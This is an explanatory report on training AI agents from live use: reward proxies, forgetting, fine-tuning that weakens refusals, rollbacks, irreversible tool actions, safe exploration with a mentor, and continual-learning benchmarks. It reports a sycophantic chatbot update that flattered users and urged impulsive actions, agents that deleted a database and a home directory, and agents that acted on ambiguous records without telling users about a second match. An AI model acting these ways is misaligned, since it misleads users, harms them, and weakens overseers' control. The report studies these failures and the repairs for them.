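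Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users, but Meta had not trained those versions to score well on it. A measure that works well for comparing models can stop working once models are trained to maximize it. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the lower scores.

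OpenAI met a similar problem on a larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

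As a hypothetical example, suppose an overly agreeable answer loses 0.2 points on the main reward but gains 0.125 from a new one. It still scores 0.075 lower than an honest answer. The same is true if the company tests a second new reward of the same size on its own. But if the company adds both, the agreeable answer scores 0.05 higher than the honest one, and training favours it.

OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the fault partly because none of them checked for sycophancy. The new version did well on general tests of behaviour, and users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings as the training, so it could show that the ratings had improved but not that better ratings were a good goal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users,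 and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Why training on one task changes others

A model doesn't keep a separate set of weights for each task, so an update for exchange requests also affects refunds. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on some task. The gradient, written g, is the direction in which a change in the weights would raise that loss fastest. One training step moves the weights a small distance η in the opposite direction. For a small step on the new task,

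change in the old task's loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is negative, the step makes the old task worse. Take a model with just two weights, where g_new = (3, 1) and g_old = (−1, 2). The sum is −3 + 2 = −1. With η = 0.1, the new task's loss falls by 1.0 and the old task's loss rises by 0.1. Ordinary training on new data has no term for the old task, so such losses can build up over thousands of steps. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

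The usual measure is backward transfer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, define it as the average change in a task's score from right after the model learned it to the end of training, over all tasks but the last. Suppose an agent learns refunds, then exchanges, then damage claims. By the end, its score on refunds has fallen from 90% to 78%, and its score on exchanges from 85% to 83%. Backward transfer is (−12 − 2) ÷ 2 = −7 percentage points.

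A model can forget a lot in an update even if its average accuracy stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the individual items that the model answered correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. If an agent gets 800 of 1,000 old claims right before training and 800 right after, it may have corrected 100 earlier errors and made 100 new ones. The new errors would be of a kind the shop's staff had stopped looking for.

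Whether a team notices damage from continued training also depends on which tests it runs. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on legal and medical material and compared each with its original. One 80-billion-parameter model looked stable on standard tests, with changes of +0.4% in knowledge and +0.7% in following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A team that tested its agent only in English would have missed this drop. None of the methods they tried for limiting such damage worked in all cases, and keeping the whole model closer to its original state also lost some of what the training had taught it.

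Forgotten skills may be partly recoverable. Kim and colleagues trained fairly small models on a series of classification tasks, then retrained only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into an answer. Retraining this layer closed about three quarters of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together after plain sequential training, and 96% to 99% of it after training with methods designed to limit forgetting. Without this repair, the model still gives users wrong answers, even though it often retains the information needed for the right ones.

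### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Refusing dangerous requests is also a learned behaviour, and training on unrelated tasks can weaken it. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave the older model LLaMA2-7B safety training with 10,000 examples, then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 5,000 school maths problems. The problems contained nothing harmful, yet afterwards the model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests. The rate was 46.4% when the further training used programming tasks instead, and 6.2% when it taught the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

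Newer models have the same weakness, though not with the same data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions and answers raised compliance the most. Maths problems mostly had little effect, but on one model they raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

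The two results for maths differ, perhaps because Alssum and colleagues trained for longer and started from a model with simpler safety training. An operator therefore can't judge the risk from the topic of the data alone. One safe update also doesn't mean that the next will be safe. Cao and colleagues repeated each kind of training three times, changing only the random seed, and in the most extreme case the results differed by 26 points.

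They also tested whether the models could still recognise harmful requests. For each original model, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests by the model's internal state, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to 38% of its original size in the typical version with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

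So the models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it had less effect on what they did. A classifier can show that this information is present, but not that the model uses it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns this information into a refusal. That would explain why refusals are easy both to break and to restore.

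### Replaying old examples

One repair is to mix examples of the old behaviour into the new training. Alssum and colleagues got the best overall results with a method called DER. It stores old prompts together with the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. The training then minimises

loss on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

averaged over the stored examples, where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. They compared DER with several alternatives. A-GEM also stores old examples but uses them only to correct steps that would harm the old task. In the example with two weights, it would replace the gradient (3, 1) with (2.8, 1.4). The old task's loss then stays about the same, and the new task's loss still falls by 0.98 instead of 1.0. LwF keeps the model's internal states on the new data close to what they were, and EWC discourages changes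 to the weights that mattered most for safety. The table gives results in percent for LLaMA2-7B.

| | Unsafe answers after maths training | Unsafe answers after code training | Maths problems solved | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 0.4 | 22.6 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 4.3 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
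| EWC | 44.8 | 8.7 | 23.8 | 8.5 |

DER needed only 250 safety examples for the 5,000 maths problems. This fits the idea that fine-tuning leaves most of what the model has learned about harm intact. Shao and colleagues got a much worse result when they tried to train safety back in afterwards, though they used different models and methods.

Live data will include some harmful material, because some users try to misuse the model. When a tenth of the maths training data was harmful, the rate of unsafe answers rose to 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 16.6% with A-GEM, but only 2.3% with DER. With LwF, the rate was 2.7%, but it jumped to 55.6% when a fifth of the data was harmful. DER also made the model too cautious. With a tenth of the data harmful, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

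Replay directly protects only the behaviour that someone thought to store. If a shop replays examples of refusing fraudulent claims, its agent may still stop subtracting earlier refunds.

### One small adapter per mistake

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes another repair, Self-Direction, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores each lesson in its own adapter. The agent first tries a task with the unchanged model. If it fails, it writes up to 24 short examples of what to do differently, and software trains a small adapter on them. The agent then tries again with the adapter loaded. When the agent fails a later task, the software can load the adapter from the most similar earlier task instead of training a new one. If the attempt with the adapter also fails, the agent tries one last time with the unchanged model.

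With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised success from 38.8% to 55.8% on GAIA (165 research and assistant tasks), from 51.7% to 65.5% on terminal tasks, and from 64.4% to 73.3% on office workflows. Part of the gain comes from the extra attempts. The unchanged model solved about 50% of GAIA tasks in at least one of three tries, so the adapters probably contributed closer to 6 points than 17 there. On a set of browser tasks, three tries with the unchanged model did as well as the full method.

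The better evidence that the lessons last comes from 185 tasks that the agent had failed before. The agent got each task three more times, with up to two attempts each time. With Self-Direction, it succeeded all three times on 18.9% of the tasks, compared with 9.7% when it only retried. Even with Self-Direction, it failed at least one of the three times on about four out of five tasks.

Separate adapters also worked better than a shared one. On GAIA, the full method recovered 27.7% of the initial failures, while a single adapter trained on all the failures recovered 16.7%, and a larger one 14.6%. Loading the least relevant adapter recovered 9.6%, fewer than just trying again, so choosing the right adapter is as important as training it. When the software could load adapters for tasks with very little in common, the success rate sometimes fell.

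An adapter takes about eight minutes to make on one high-end processor and 85 megabytes to store. Deleting it removes its lesson without affecting any others, but adapters work only with the model they came from, so a new base model needs new adapters. Because the software loads an adapter only after a failure, a bad one can't spoil a task that the model already gets right. This protection works only if failures are reported correctly. In the benchmarks, an automatic checker reported them before the agent tried again, but at the refund desk, the first attempt may already have paid the wrong person.

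### One set of weights, every user

A company normally runs many copies of the same weights. When it replaces them, every later conversation uses the new weights, whatever the user's settings or history. OpenAI said at the time of the GPT-4o update that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault in a shared model also tends to push all its users in the same direction, so their mistakes don't cancel out. Good corrections spread equally fast, which is a large part of the appeal of training on live use.

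A company can limit the damage by releasing an update in stages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that businesses using reinforcement learning in production usually let it control one narrow component and leave the rest of the system unchanged. They also use shadow tests, in which the new version processes real cases without acting on them, along with cautious A/B tests, monitoring and a fallback. For example, a shop could let a trained model choose the refund procedure while ordinary software enforces a maximum payment.

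Small release stages are poor at catching rare faults, especially when versions change quickly. Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day, and its new version pays the wrong customer in one conversation out of 10,000. The version would make about 100 such payments a day if released to everyone, but only about one if released to 1% of users, so even a full day's trial at 1% has a 37% chance of missing the fault. If the next version replaces it after five hours, the chance of seeing at least one case is only 19%.

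Rollback, or returning to an earlier checkpoint, is simple if the fault is obvious and recent. With a new version every five hours, a fault that takes a week to notice may have more than 30 newer versions built on top of it. If one update caused the fault, developers can find that update in about six tests by testing the middle version and halving the range each time. But no single update is responsible for a habit that grows a little with each one, as Composer's needless questions may have done.

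OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. It began the rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because a sudden switch could have caused new problems. By then, some users may already have acted on the sycophantic version's answers.

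## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Restoring an earlier checkpoint resets a model's weights, but it does not bring back records the agent deleted or money it sent to strangers. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts such errors with a chatbot's wrong answer, which a user can read and discard before anything outside the conversation changes. An agent with tools may do damage before anyone notices. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports on a coding agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

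Most algorithms with a regret guarantee try every option, which is sensible only if no single try can do too much harm. In a standard bandit problem, payoffs lie between fixed limits, so one bad choice loses at most the difference between them. Where actions change the agent's situation, theorists usually assume that the agent restarts periodically or can reach any situation from any other. An agent that tries two refund procedures 25 times each relies on the harm from each try being limited. If one procedure sometimes deleted the customer database, any of its 25 tries could do so.

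Small risks also add up. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a risk of about 0.001% per action.

A typical regret guarantee ensures only that the average loss per action tends to zero. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1/2 on the first action, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The average risk tends to zero, but the chance of surviving 999 actions is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1,000, which is one in a thousand.

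### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore change what the agent has to maximise. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a serious medical error. The payoff in round t, written μₜ, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The objective is the product

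μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is the chance of getting through all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

The mentor is a supervisor with a fixed way of handling cases. In each round the agent sees a case and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what they would do. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality it could see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

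The agent also needs some reason to apply the mentor's answer from one case to another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent handles a case the way the mentor handled an earlier one, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases.

Even then, an agent that rarely asks can fail almost every time. The proof divides the possible cases into sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others. With a million rounds, two possible actions, 10,000 equal sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections contain no question. The agent has to guess in those sections and takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. If L = 1 and cases are spread evenly along a line of length 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over 450,000 wrong actions these risks add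 up to 11.25, so the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds safely is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to do so.

In general, if an agent's rate of asking tends to zero, there are worlds where its regret approaches 1, the worst possible value. The agent has to keep asking at a steady rate to avoid near-certain disaster in those worlds.

The outlook is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class, roughly one where a learner that receives corrections makes few mistakes. The 64 possible return windows for December orders form such a class, since an agent can find the right one after at most six mistakes. The 10,000 unrelated sections do not make learning this easy. For learnable classes, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

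1. The agent gives a weight to each policy the mentor might have.
2. In a few rounds chosen at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of policies that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise it draws a policy according to the weights and looks at the action this policy recommends.
4. It searches its saved answers for the most similar case in which the mentor took that same action. If the case is close enough, the agent acts. If not, it asks and saves the answer.

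The weights limit the number of wrong actions, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. With 20 expected wrong actions, L = 1 and a maximum distance of 0.001, the total added risk is at most 20 × 0.001 = 2%. Halving the maximum distance halves this limit, but the agent then needs about twice as many saved answers to cover the same range of cases if cases differ in one respect, and about 1,000 times as many if they differ in ten.

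Plaut and colleagues prove that with suitable settings, regret and the rate of asking both tend to zero as the number of rounds grows. A longer job has a lower total risk because the agent chooses its maximum distance according to the length of the job, and is stricter from the start when it has more rounds ahead.

### When one action decides the rest

The agent's only goal in this model is to avoid catastrophe, but a refund agent also has to settle claims. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to environments with lasting states, where an action can trap the agent permanently.

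In Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which. Some definitions of regret would count the agent in Hell as a success, because they only compare its actions with the best ones available from its current state, and in Hell every action is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent Hell, the agent gets one unit of reward less than the mentor in every later round.

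The same algorithm works here. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds the agent's wrong actions add up to a 1% risk of ending up somewhere the mentor would not. Even if the agent then loses all later reward, the expected loss is about 1% of 10,000, or 100 units. For longer jobs, this risk tends to zero, and so does the average loss per round.

The number of questions is a serious obstacle. Without constants and slower-growing factors, the bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 questions when cases differ in one respect, 534,000 when they differ in ten, and 934,000 when they differ in a hundred. Customers' messages differ in far more than ten respects, though perhaps only a few matter. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a set of past examples to reduce the number of questions, but say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

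### Learning with nobody to ask

An agent that handles refunds at night may have no supervisor. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), an agent has two choices in each round. It can abstain and earn exactly 0, or it can commit, which means following a policy that already works in familiar cases. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes only gradually as cases become less familiar, and an agent that abstains doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

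The following example proves that caution is necessary. Suppose a case's distance from familiar ones is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If committing earns 1 minus the distance, an agent that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss. Many standard bandit algorithms do this because they begin by trying every option once.

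Caution is not always enough, though. Suppose all 1,000 cases are at a distance of 1,000, and committing earns either 1 every time or −999 every time. The agent can find out which by committing once, but it may lose 999. Never committing avoids that risk, but gives up a total of 1,000 if committing would have earned 1 each time. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee a low average regret when every case is this unfamiliar.

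Their own algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar cases and always abstains outside it. The boundary's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or 13.8 for a million. Inside, the algorithm divides the cases into small boxes and tracks the average reward in each. It stops committing in a box once

average reward + allowance for noise + allowance for differences within the box < 0.

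Until then, the agent assumes the best about the box, so it can make bad mistakes inside the boundary, but their size is limited. If cases come independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret tends to zero.

The result depends on abstaining always being safe and losing nothing. But a customer who gets no answer may lose money, and a driverless car can't safely do nothing at 100 km/h. The algorithm must also be given how quickly rewards can change and how noisy they are. If either value is too low, the algorithm's allowances are too small, and it may give up on a box where committing would have been worthwhile.

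### Keeping losses within a budget

Conservative bandits take a different approach, for cases where a business already has an acceptable method and wants to try others without losing too much. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, write the constraint as

μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × [μ(b₁) + … + μ(bₜ)] for every t,

where μ is the average payoff of an action, aᵢ is the agent's choice on task i, bᵢ is what the existing method, or baseline, would have chosen, and α is the share of the baseline's reward that the business is willing to risk. The algorithm has to satisfy this with high probability.

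Suppose the shop's usual procedure satisfies 70% of customers and α is 0.1. The agent must then satisfy at least 63% on average at every point. A new procedure might satisfy nobody, so the agent first uses the usual one nine times. That gives 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 expected satisfied customers, which is the minimum for ten claims, so the tenth claim can be a trial. Once the agent is confident that the new procedure satisfies at least half of customers, each trial falls at most 0.13 below the 0.63 minimum. Each use of the usual procedure exceeds that minimum by 0.07, so two uses make up for one trial.

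Earlier algorithms of this type either took the most promising action or fell back on the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues found them too cautious, mainly because they underestimated how well the agent had done so far. In a simulation where the algorithm could check the constraint exactly, it had almost the same regret as one with no constraint. Their improved version estimates past rewards more tightly and picks the most promising action that fits the budget. They also let the business check the constraint only periodically, which leaves more room for trials between checks.

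The budget protects against a run of modest losses but not against disaster. The theory again assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover a loss as large as a deleted database. Unused budget also accumulates. After 10,000 claims with the old procedure, the constraint would allow the shop's agent to fail its next 1,111 customers in a row. To prevent this, the shop would need a separate limit on recent losses. For refunds, it can use ordinary software to refuse any above $200 and stop them all after $2,000 in a day. This caps the loss from refunds at a known amount, so ordinary learning methods become reasonable again.

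### Does the agent notice that a case is unfamiliar?

The algorithms that use a mentor assume the agent can measure exactly how similar two cases are. Language model agents have no such measure, and their own confidence is a poor substitute. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run, when an agent may be about to make a payment.

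A wrong action can also look familiar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Deleting temporary files is routine, so a check for unusual actions might well have allowed the deletion.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such mix-ups in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, using requests like cancelling a named customer's flight reservation. They varied what a search showed when two reservations matched the name. The table gives the percentage of runs in which agents acted. Acting was a mistake in every row except the first. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6.

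| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80 | 96–100 |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79 | 93–100 |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Both matches | 20 | 0 |

The newest models are far more careful, but only when they get a warning. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether there are one or two matches, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. A more capable model can't solve this, so the fix has to be made in the search tool.

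One experiment added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated retail desk. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Another version of the search required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. With this version, task completion stayed close to its level with a single customer, provided the customer knew the street and told the truth.

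Agents also ignore warnings they have already received. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act on one and hold back or ask on the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. When the warning appeared only during the task, agents had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of failures. The prospect of lasting effects did not make agents more careful. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Newer models may do better, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

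### Is there a reliable mentor?

The guarantees are only that an agent will do almost as well as its mentor. If the mentor has a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster in each case, an agent that copies it perfectly has a 63% chance of causing one within 10,000 cases. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

Real supervisors can also mislead an agent. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a search counted two matching reservations. When users wrongly added that there was only one, a group of 18 earlier agents acted in 78% of runs, up from 65% without that claim. A false claim about the record itself had the opposite effect. When users said that a folder was empty but its record showed one item, 27 agents acted in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when users made no claim. The agents apparently treated that claim as something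 to check.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) presents a theory in which an agent learns which imperfect experts are worth consulting and how to correct their answers. Its guarantee assumes that the best correction rule for each expert is fixed. This assumption could hold for a supervisor who always approves slightly too much, but not for one who becomes careless towards the end of a shift.

Supervisors also see only some of an agent's decisions. Anthropic found that in coding sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. A person may approve a plan to clean up old files without seeing the command that deletes the wrong folder.

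Agents need to ask about the right things, too. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) sets tasks with missing or contradictory information that an agent discovers only while working. Some agents never noticed the problem, some noticed it and still went wrong, and others asked broad, imprecise questions. The benchmark's score penalises unnecessary questions and missed problems. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score improved its questions and its success rate, including on kinds of task it hadn't been trained on.

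### Which actions are final?

If a shop knew which actions nobody could undo, it could require approval only for those. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from tools that only read data to those with permanent effects. By its definition, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if it was fully recorded, the agent has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A card refund no longer meets the last condition once the customer has seen it.

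The classification proved difficult. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI assistant's help and agreed with 75. In most of the other cases, Sufi judged the action harder to undo than the original rating indicated. Many toolmakers also provide hints about whether their tools are destructive, and ratings based on these hints differed from Waghmare and Sufi's in 118 of 481 cases. Neither comparison shows which rating was right, but an agent that relies on such labels could treat a permanent action as reversible.

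Whether someone can undo an action also depends on what happens afterwards. In one test, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later work. Merging the saved copy with the current file removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. *POLAR* (2026) notes that research has moved from treating reversibility as a simple yes or no to treating it as a matter of degree.

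An agent that asks for approval whenever an action might be hard to undo soon becomes a burden to its supervisor. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack and found that the rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. A supervisor who gets that many harmless requests may start approving them without reading.

Redesigning the tools can reduce the number of actions that can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that once an agent has taken such an action, a better model or prompt can't remove the harm. Designers can add ways to reverse or compensate for actions, or leave the irreversible step until last. For example, the refund desk could hold each payment for an hour before sending it, though everyone would then wait longer for a refund.

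The delay helps only if somebody hears about the problem in time. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool for restoring what they had cancelled or deleted. With it, agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted when the search counted a second match, and 11 of those 12 told the user about that match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

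## How benchmarks score the learning period

Suppose the shop tests two refund agents on 100 claims each. Agent A gets 20% of its first 50 claims right and 95% of all later ones. Agent B doesn't learn and gets 80% right throughout. Without memory, A would have stayed at 20%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the last 50 claims | 95% | 80% |
| Correct claims out of 100 | 57.5 | 80 |
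| Gain: correct claims minus those of the same agent without memory | 37.5 | 0 |
| Correct claims out of 1,000 | 912.5 | 800 |

A has the better final score and the larger gain, but B settled more of these 100 customers' claims correctly. A doesn't match B's total until claim 250, when each has settled 200 correctly. A shop expecting a thousand claims should therefore choose A, but B is better for a shop that needs an agent for only 200 claims after Christmas. If A can make its early mistakes in a copy of the refund system, the shop should compare final scores, for the same reason that simple regret suits a rehearsal. Gain measures only how much an agent improves, so an agent that goes from 5% to 50% has a large gain even though B is more accurate throughout.

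### Scoring each task before the agent learns from it

The totals in this example rely on score-then-update, which scores each task before the agent may learn from it. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the idea in 1984 under the name "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". He wanted to judge a forecasting method by how well it predicts each observation from the earlier ones alone. Scoring first means the agent can't have memorised the answer, and the operator needs no separate test set because every task serves as a test.

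João Gama and colleagues studied the method in 2013 for data streams in which the right answers can change. An average over the whole stream includes every early mistake, so it understates how good the learner has become. They therefore looked at averages over a recent window and averages weighted by a fading factor α, which shrinks the weight of each result every time a new one arrives. After 100 claims, agent A scores 57.5% with equal weights, 75.0% with α = 0.98 and 89.6% with α = 0.95. Agent B scores 80% in all three cases. The choice of α determines how much the early customers count and, in this example, which agent looks better.

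*StreamBench* (2024) applied this to language model agents. The agent answers a question, learns only whether the answer was right, and may use that feedback on the next question. The experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues followed the same rule. This rule requires a verdict on every task, but a refund desk may not learn of a mistake until a customer complains weeks later.

### Six jobs with something to learn

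Most agent benchmarks consist of unrelated tasks, so remembering earlier tasks does little to help an agent. *Continual Learning Bench* (CL-Bench; Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six long tasks in which earlier cases help with later ones. Each task has a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training, and two or three experts in the field checked that it was realistic.

| Task | Cases | What the agent can learn | Reward |
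|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 19, in two code libraries | where the relevant code and tests are | share of 40 steps saved, or 0 if the fix fails |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 scans | which transmitters exist, even when silent | overlap with the channels truly in use |
| Estimating survival from an invented disease | 20, from five studies | how patients' traits affect survival | improvement on using the study's average |
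| Querying a database | 40 questions | what the obscure tables and columns mean | share of 15 queries saved, or 0 if the answer is wrong |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | the fixed habits of three opponents | profit |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | growth rates by product and city | 1 minus the relative error |

Some of the tasks change partway. After question 20, a migration renames database tables and moves prices to a new column, leaving outdated values in the old one.

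Every system works through the cases in order, and Asawa and colleagues compare it with its stateless baseline:

gain = reward with experience − reward without it

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average without) ÷ (highest possible average − average without)

For example, the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 of a possible 40 on the database task with experience and 8.2 without. It gained 13.85 points out of a possible 31.8, so its normalised gain is 43.6%. Asawa and colleagues divide by the room for improvement so that they can average results across tasks with very different scales. They also report a normalised reward, which replaces the system's own baseline with that of GPT-5.4 without memory, so that they can rank systems on how well they do as well as how much they improve.

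The table gives results in percent for seven of the 12 systems, with the cost of a full run.

| | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.4 |
| Full record in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.6 |
| Mem0, which retrieves ten relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 |
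| Notes the agent rewrites itself | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.3 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 |
| Notes the agent rewrites itself | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.5 |

Keeping the whole record in the context worked best, and the most expensive memory system was among the worst. The exact order is less certain because the margins of error on the rewards range from about 3 to 9 points. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and the full record had almost the same gain, but Mem0's reward was lower because it started from a lower baseline, which a buyer looking only at gain would miss.

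The system with the best average gain also improved very unevenly across tasks. Based on the published totals, Sonnet 4.6 with the full record achieved about 71% of its possible improvement in furniture sales but only 3% in poker. Experience sometimes made results worse. Over the 120 poker hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) without memory, 340 with the full record, and only 115 when it kept its own notes. Five of the 12 systems did worse in poker with experience than without, though some of these declines may be due to chance.

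Luck in the baseline makes gains harder to trust. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly all the tests with experience five times and averaged the results, but they ran each baseline only once. Their published margins of error for gain therefore don't include variation in the baseline. In poker, the five systems based on GPT-5.4 won between 65 and 142 big blinds without memory. Differences in their software may explain part of that spread, but a lucky baseline run would directly reduce the measured gain.

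Agents often held on to early, wrong beliefs even after learning that their answers were incorrect, but some overreacted. One forecasting agent decided it had overpredicted sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. A year later, it decided that this was too low and forecast growth from 321 to 580. On the survival task, one agent ignored useful evidence it had seen in earlier studies and submitted the same estimate for 28 of 36 patient groups.

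Asawa and colleagues also split gain into stability, measured on the first case after each change in the task, and plasticity, measured on all other cases. The stability figure is calculated from few cases. In the database task, it uses only questions 1 and 21, and at question 1 the agent has no experience to retain.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which calculates its averages slightly differently, still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026. Sonnet 4.6 with the full record had the highest reward, 0.196, and tied with Claude Code for the highest gain, 0.241. No system used a model newer than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can learn.

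Better memory software has since raised scores on at least one of the tasks. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), the software stores lessons from the changing database and can also query the database to check them. This raised the reward from 20.0 to 22.6 and cut the average number of queries from 5.6 to 4.7, compared with lessons drawn only from past attempts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a newer and larger test, has 120 series of five assignments each, covering 89 professional roles.

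### Practice that does not count

CL-Bench includes the first attempt in the total. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, instead lets agents practise first in its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The benchmark uses an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. The agent plays ten games, taking notes, and knows that only the last two count. Its score is the better of those two. Under these rules, agent A from the refund desk would easily beat agent B.

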